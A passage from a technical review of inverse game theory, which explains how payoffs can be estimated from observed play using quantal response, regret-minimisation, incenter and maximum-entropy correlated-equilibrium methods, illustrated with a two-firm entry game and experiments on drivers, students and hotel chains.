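| 5 | Usually no estimate | 0.08 |

At a precision of 5, firm 2 stays out of an empty market about once in 22,000 months, so firm 1 would probably never see it happen. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action. They also propose replacing a commitment with a mixed strategy if the follower nearly always responds to that commitment in the same way. In simulated games this helped with fairly precise followers, but it helped less as the followers came closer to perfect rationality. All their tests are simulations because they had no access to suitable data on real people.

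### Can the model fit anything?

These results depend on the logit formula, which assumes a particular distribution of errors. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that for any payoffs, and any observed play in which every action has positive probability, some distribution of errors with an average of zero makes that play a quantal response equilibrium.

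For example, suppose both firms in the entry game enter in 90% of months. Entering then loses each firm 0.7 on average, so both should enter less often. But suppose each firm judges the payoff from staying out correctly, overestimates the payoff from entering by 2 in 90% of months, and underestimates it by 18 in the other 10%. These errors average zero. Entering looks like a gain of 1.3 in 90% of months and a loss of 18.7 in the others, so each firm enters in 90% of months, as its rival expects.

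Haile and colleagues prove that the problem remains if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. For the second case, suppose both errors in the example are evenly distributed between −10 and 10. The error for entering is the error for staying out plus 2, with 20 subtracted if the result exceeds 10. The difference between the errors is then 2 in 90% of months and −18 in the other 10%, as before. Requiring both conditions, as the logit formula does, rules out some behaviour.

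If every set of payoffs can explain the play, then play in one game contains no information about payoffs, which is worse for an observer than partial identification. Haile and colleagues point out that this matters less in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. They present the result as a reason for better tests, not as an argument against quantal response equilibrium.

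### Restricting the errors

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of that paper. They drop the errors and instead place four conditions directly on how choices depend on payoffs:

- Players use every action with positive probability.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often.
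- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

The last condition rules out the 90% example. In the entry game, a firm must enter more than half the time if its rival enters less than two-thirds, and less than half the time if its rival enters more. Only 36% of possible pairs of entry rates satisfy this for both firms. In a version of matching pennies in which one player can win 9 instead of 1, Goeree and colleagues find that only about 17% of possible outcomes satisfy the conditions.

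Goeree and colleagues also show that, as the prize of 9 grows, the player who can win it should more often choose the action that can win it. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the prize has no effect on that player's choices. Laboratory experiments with games of this kind show the effect that Goeree and colleagues predict, so a player's choices contain information about their own payoffs.

These conditions still allow many payoffs. If each firm enters two-thirds of the time, the conditions imply only that d_O + 2d_E is positive. The logit formula implies the same thing when the precision is unknown.

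A player's choices satisfy the four conditions if the errors in judging payoffs can take any value and swapping them between actions doesn't change their joint distribution. Other plausible errors may lead to choices that violate the conditions. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and a player judges the last two almost perfectly, but the error in judging the first has a standard deviation of 10. The player then chooses the worst action 42% of the time, the best 58%, and the middle one almost never.

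The four conditions also allow formulas that differ from the logit in what an observer can recover. Under the power rule, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its payoff raised to a fixed power. The table gives the chance of choosing the better of two options when λ and the power are both 1.

| Payoffs of the two options | Logit | Power rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 67% |
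| 2 and 4 | 88% | 67% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 60% |

If λ is known, the logit formula identifies the size of payoff differences but not a constant added to all payoffs, while the power rule identifies such a constant but not the scale. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which choices became no less random when payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred, a result that fits the power rule better.

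Haile and colleagues recommend testing the model on several games at once, assuming that errors have the same distribution in all of them. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. A single distribution explained how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma game, but other studies found that the best-fitting precision varies between games, with the size of the payoffs, and as players gain experience. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that put the precision, λ, anywhere between 4 and 16 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. An observer who assumes 4 for players whose precision is 16 would estimate every payoff difference as four times its true size.

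## How do methods pick one answer among many, and how well do they predict?

When many payoffs fit the data, an analyst who needs one forecast has to choose among them. Every method does this by adding a rule, such as taking the payoffs in the middle of the feasible set or making the predicted play as random as possible. The rule is an assumption, and the data can't show whether it is right.

In the mixed equilibrium of the entry game, each firm enters two-thirds of the time. The payoff differences d_O = 2 and d_E = −1 fit this play, but so do d_O = −2 and d_E = 1. The observed play doesn't determine the signs, so if a method returns one answer, the signs must come from the method's own rule.

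### Minimising regret without ending at zero

Feik and colleagues choose the payoff parameters θ that minimise the suboptimality loss, which is the total regret averaged over all observations. The min-max method also minimises total regret. The loss is convex when payoffs are linear in θ, because the gain from each switch is then linear in θ, and a sum of maximums of linear functions is convex.

All-zero payoffs again fit any observed play, since they leave no regret, so analysts normalise the payoffs by fixing their overall size. This should remove only the scale, but in the entry game the choice of normalisation can also determine the sign of the payoffs. The table shows the payoffs with the least regret under four normalisations, and the entry rate they predict if both firms receive a subsidy of 0.3 and keep mixing.

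| Normalisation | d_O, d_E | Predicted entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| They add up to 1 | 2, −1 | 77% |
| They add up to 1 and neither is negative | 1, 0 | 100% |
| d_O and −d_E add up to 1 and neither is negative | 0.67, −0.33 | 97% |
| Their squares add up to 1 | 0.89, −0.45 or −0.89, 0.45 | 89% or 44% |

The first row is exactly right only because the true payoffs add up to 1. If the analyst had required the estimated payoffs to add up to −1, the answer would have been the matching game. Feik and colleagues suggest the kind of normalisation in the second row, which suits costs and other numbers that can't be negative but here excludes the true payoffs. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) uses the kind in the last row to exclude zero when fitting the costs of a single decision-maker. This normalisation doesn't determine the sign.

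### Regret when the data contain errors

An older approach uses the slopes of players' payoffs. In an equilibrium with continuous choices, no player's payoff can rise in the direction of another permitted choice. This condition is a variational inequality, and finding payoffs that satisfy it at the observed play is an inverse variational inequality problem. If no payoffs satisfy it exactly, the analyst can choose those that minimise the largest violation. To calculate a violation, the analyst multiplies the slope of each player's payoff by the distance to another choice and adds the results across players.

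Suppose two firms sell at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂, as before, and each can produce up to 12 units. Both produce 4 in equilibrium, but the observer records 3.5 for firm 1. At that point firm 1's profit rises at a rate of 12 − 7 − 4 = 1, and the furthest permitted output is 8.5 units away, so firm 1's part of the violation is 1 × 8.5 = 8.5. Its regret is only 0.25, because it would earn 16 instead of 15.75 by producing 4.

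Since the slope exaggerates small errors, a search can reduce the violation by making the estimated payoffs flatter, so that they hardly depend on what the players do. Feik and colleagues compared the slope method with minimising regret on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms sell in up to seven markets. Each method fitted 20 noisy equilibria and then predicted play in 50 new conditions. With almost no noise, both predicted nearly perfectly. Once the errors exceeded about 5% of the firms' outputs, the slope method's predictions became much worse, while the regret method's worsened gradually. With noisy data, more observations made the slope method's predictions worse but improved the regret method's.

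This advantage disappears in the entry game because a firm's expected payoff is linear in its own entry probability. The slope therefore gives the exact gain from any switch, and the two losses are equal. The same is true of every game with finitely many actions.

As mentioned earlier, Feik and colleagues prove that low regret means play close to an equilibrium in games that are monotone enough. The exact bound is

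(μ − L/2) · (squared distance to the nearest equilibrium) ≤ total regret,

where μ measures how strongly monotone the game is and L how fast the slope of a player's payoff changes with their own choice. The two-firm example has μ = 1 and L = 2, so the left side is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. A direct calculation gives a better result for this game, since the squared distance is at most four times the total regret. The entry game isn't monotone, so the theorem doesn't apply to it at all.

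### The middle of the feasible set

If a set of payoffs fits the data, so does any positive multiple of it, so the feasible set is a cone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose choosing its incenter, the direction that makes the largest angle with the nearest boundary:

maximise over θ the smallest angle between θ and any vector outside the feasible set.

Each observation adds boundaries to the set, and errors in the data move them. The incenter is the direction that stays in the set under the largest such movement. The circumcenter instead minimises the largest angle to any member of the set, and so minimises the worst-case error if the true direction is in the set.

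In a flat triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, the incenter is 2 away from every side but 10.2 from the furthest corner. The circumcenter, the centre of the smallest circle around the triangle, is only 6.5 from the furthest corner, but it lies on the longest side, so a tiny error could exclude it. The circumcenter is also harder to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that even finding the member of the set furthest from a given direction is NP-hard in general, whereas the incenter is the solution of a convex problem.

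*Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the variational inequality to extend the incenter to games. Its program finds the smallest payoffs under which every deviation from the observed play causes a loss, with a larger minimum loss for larger deviations.

Suppose an observer has seen both pure equilibria of the entry game, which implies d_O ≥ 0 and d_E ≤ 0. The incenter is then d_O = 1 and d_E = −1, halfway between the two boundaries. These payoffs imply a mixed equilibrium with an entry rate of 50%, while the true rate is 67%.

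The answer also depends on how the observer writes down the payoffs. In the other notation from the first section, a firm earns v alone and v + δ against a rival, so the same firms and data give v ≥ 0 and v + δ ≤ 0. The incenter is now v = 1 and δ = −2.41, or d_E = −1.41, and the implied entry rate is 41%. Angles depend on the coordinates, so an analyst who uses the incenter also assumes that one set of coordinates is the natural one.

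In the mixed equilibrium, the feasible set is a line, which has no interior, so the convex program has no solution. For such cases, Cui and colleagues provide a version that allows violations of the constraints but penalises them, along with the size of the payoffs. If the penalty on size is light, this version avoids setting all payoffs to zero, because the required margins make the loss positive there. For the mixed equilibrium it gives d_O = 0.12 and d_E = 0.25, so a firm would gain by entering whatever its rival does. A firm that enters two-thirds of the time is further from never entering than from always entering, and larger deviations need larger margins, so the method guards mainly against a switch to never entering. Neither feasible direction makes both values positive, as the method does, and it predicts that both firms always enter.

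Cui and colleagues tested their methods on three kinds of simulated game:

- In 50 games of price competition, two firms chose prices. Each firm's sales depended on both prices and on an economic indicator. The best incenter method had an average error of 0.66 in the payoffs, against 0.98 for the best competing method.
- In 50 games of quantity competition between three firms, the corresponding errors were 0.56 and 1.09. The error in predicted play was 1.2, against 3.2.
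- In a traffic game on the 76 road links of a standard model of Sioux Falls, the incenter methods beat randomly chosen costs. The other methods could not handle a game of this size.

The payoff errors are distances between normalised vectors. If the vectors have length one, an error of 0.66 means that the estimate points about 39 degrees away from the true vector. The method behind these figures also required the estimated game to be monotone, so some of its advantage comes from that extra knowledge. The observed equilibria had no added noise, so these tests don't check whether the incenter is robust to errors, which is the main argument for using it.

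### Predicting play without choosing payoffs

Waugh and colleagues predict play directly. They assume a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights w that all players share. The predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play under every possible w. Regret now means the largest gain any one player could make by switching. The condition covers every w because the observer can't rule any out, and if the prediction had more regret under some w, players with those weights would prefer their actual behaviour.

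Written directly, this condition multiplies unknown weights by unknown probabilities. Waugh and colleagues found an equivalent that is linear. Let r_f(σ) be the average change in a player's features if that player made the switch f under play σ, so that the gain from the switch is w·r_f(σ). The observed play is σ and the predicted play is σ̂. The condition holds if and only if, for every switch f,

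r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_f(g) · r_g(σ),

where the weights η_f(g) are nonnegative and add up to one. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no switch gains more under the prediction than the best switch gains under the observed play. The predictions that satisfy these equations form the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, or ICE polytope.

The polytope usually contains many predictions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy:

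maximise −Σₐ σ̂(a) · log σ̂(a) over the ICE polytope.

A prediction's log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Among predictions in the polytope, the one with maximum entropy has the smallest log loss in the worst case.

In practice they solve the dual problem, which has a vector θ_f of weights for each switch instead of a probability for each outcome. The prediction then has the form

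σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a)),

so an outcome is unlikely if players would regret it under these weights. With seven drivers, four routes and four features, there are 16,384 outcomes but only 84 switches and 336 weights. Each θ_f has the same form as a vector of payoffs. In the 2011 version of the paper, Waugh and colleagues average them into a single estimate.

We can work out the polytope for the entry game using one feature for entering alone and one for entering together. As before, b is the probability that both firms enter, f₁ and f₂ that only firm 1 or only firm 2 does, and n that neither does. If firm 1 stayed out whenever it would have entered, its features would change by (−f₁, −b). If it entered whenever it would have stayed out, they would change by (n, f₂). When the observed play is the mixed equilibrium, these vectors are (−2/9, −4/9) and (1/9, 2/9), and firm 2's are the same.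 The second number is twice the first in both vectors, and so in every average of them. The prediction must therefore satisfy b = 2f₁ = 2f₂ and f₁ = f₂ = 2n. Only the observed play satisfies these equations, so the polytope is a single point and maximizing entropy doesn't affect the prediction.

The prediction for the same game is therefore exact, but it does not determine the sign of the payoffs. One solution of the dual gives weights of (−0.46, 0.23) for the switch to staying out and (0.46, −0.23) for the switch to entering. The first pair of weights gives the matching game, and the second gives the original game. Their average is zero, the same trivial answer as before.

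The assumption of shared weights matters more when firm 1 always enters and firm 2 always stays out. The polytope then contains every mixture of the two pure equilibria, and the maximum-entropy mixture gives each a probability of one half. The method therefore predicts that firm 2 will have the market half the time, although the observer has never seen it enter. If each firm has its own weights, the polytope contains only the observed play.

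Waugh and colleagues require that any payoffs giving the observed play low regret also give the predicted play low regret in the new game. No prediction can meet this requirement here when the subsidy is 0.3. The observed play has zero regret under both the original and the matching payoffs, so the prediction would have to be a correlated equilibrium of both subsidised games. Firm 1 would stay out when told to only if 0.7f₂ ≥ 2.3n in the first game and 1.7n ≥ 1.3f₂ in the second, which forces f₂ and n to be zero. Firm 2's conditions force f₁ to be zero too. Both firms would then always enter, but each would lose 0.7 in the first game. The method therefore has to allow some violation, and the analyst has to choose how heavily to penalise it.

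### Drivers, students and hotels

In their first experiment, Waugh and colleagues simulated seven drivers who each chose one of four routes home. The drivers cared mostly about time and a little about fuel, and played a correlated equilibrium chosen to give the group a high total payoff. The method came close to its best performance with only 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better predictions only after about 10,000 observations. The method never matched the drivers exactly, because it doesn't assume that they coordinate for the good of the group.

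The researchers then changed the game and predicted play without new data. The table compares the method's log loss with that of logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which used the same features. In these games, uniformly random play has a loss of about 6.8, and the true distribution has a loss of about 2.7.

| Change | Logistic regression | Maximum-entropy ICE |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
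| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

For the new highway, the method closes about 90% of the gap between random play and the truth, compared with 64% for logistic regression. But the simulated drivers' payoffs had the form the method assumed, with exactly the features it used.

In the second experiment, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market. Each entrant earned about 10 − kE, where E was the number of entrants and k was unknown to the students. The ICE method predicted their choices better than logistic regression when expected payoff was the only feature. With summaries of past play added, logistic regression predicted better with little data and the ICE method predicted better with more. Much of the students' behaviour apparently depended on their recent experience.

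The third used records of six mid-priced hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. In each quarter, each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which gives 729 possible outcomes. In more than 80% of the 2,205 observations, no chain did anything. Waugh and colleagues compared three methods with a baseline that used only the frequencies of past outcomes.

| Method | Improvement in log loss, all quarters | Improvement when at least one chain acted |
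|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| A model of each chain as a lone decision-maker | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| ICE | 6.3% | 6.3% |

All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the gain came from predicting which one. This suggests that the chains respond to one another, but the gain is small. The researchers also changed the method for this test. It matched the observed regrets and payoffs instead of only limiting regret. It also treated the chains as interchangeable, which the researchers acknowledge is wrong.

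### Good predictions from wrong payoffs

A method can predict well in games like those it has seen even if its payoffs are wrong. Suppose two firms choose prices x₁ and x₂, and s is an economic indicator. Consider two possible versions of firm 1's sales, with firm 2's sales following the same pattern:

- Sales are s − x₁ + x₂, so firm 1 gains customers when its rival raises its price.
- Sales are 2s − x₁, so the rival's price doesn't matter.

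If the firms have no costs, both charge s in equilibrium in both versions. An observer could watch thousands of markets with different values of s, predict every new price perfectly, and still not know whether the firms compete. Suppose s is 4 and the government caps firm 2's price at 2. Firm 1 lowers its price from 4 to 3 in the first version and keeps it at 4 in the second.

The price-competition games that Cui and colleagues simulated have the same problem. Each firm's payoffs depend on four unknown numbers, one each for its own price, its rival's price, the indicator and a constant. Only the indicator varies between observations, and it moves the equilibrium prices along a straight line. So as long as no price reaches a limit, the 500 equilibria give only two independent equations for each firm. This helps explain why even the best estimates were far from the true payoffs.

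Feik and colleagues also note that their method can predict play perfectly even when its estimated payoffs are wrong, and they treat prediction as the natural measure of success. That is reasonable if the analyst only wants to forecast play in similar conditions.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested how well three methods predict play and recover payoffs in a simulated game of chicken, in which two drivers each go or wait. Their best method treats the observed play as a mixture of the corners of the correlated equilibrium region, and finds the payoffs and mixture that make the data most likely. With 2,000 observations, it predicted play most accurately of the three. Its average error in the payoff weights was 0.084. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for every weight would have given an error of 0.15. The other two methods had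 errors of 0.126 and 0.131, only slightly better than that guess. Any payoffs whose correlated equilibria include the observed frequencies make the data equally likely, so a close fit can't distinguish between them.

To check a forecast of a policy's effects, the analyst needs data from before and after a similar change. The Texas hotel data can't provide this for regulation because each county's regulation measures stayed the same for all 15 years. Waugh and colleagues did find that these measures improved their predictions.
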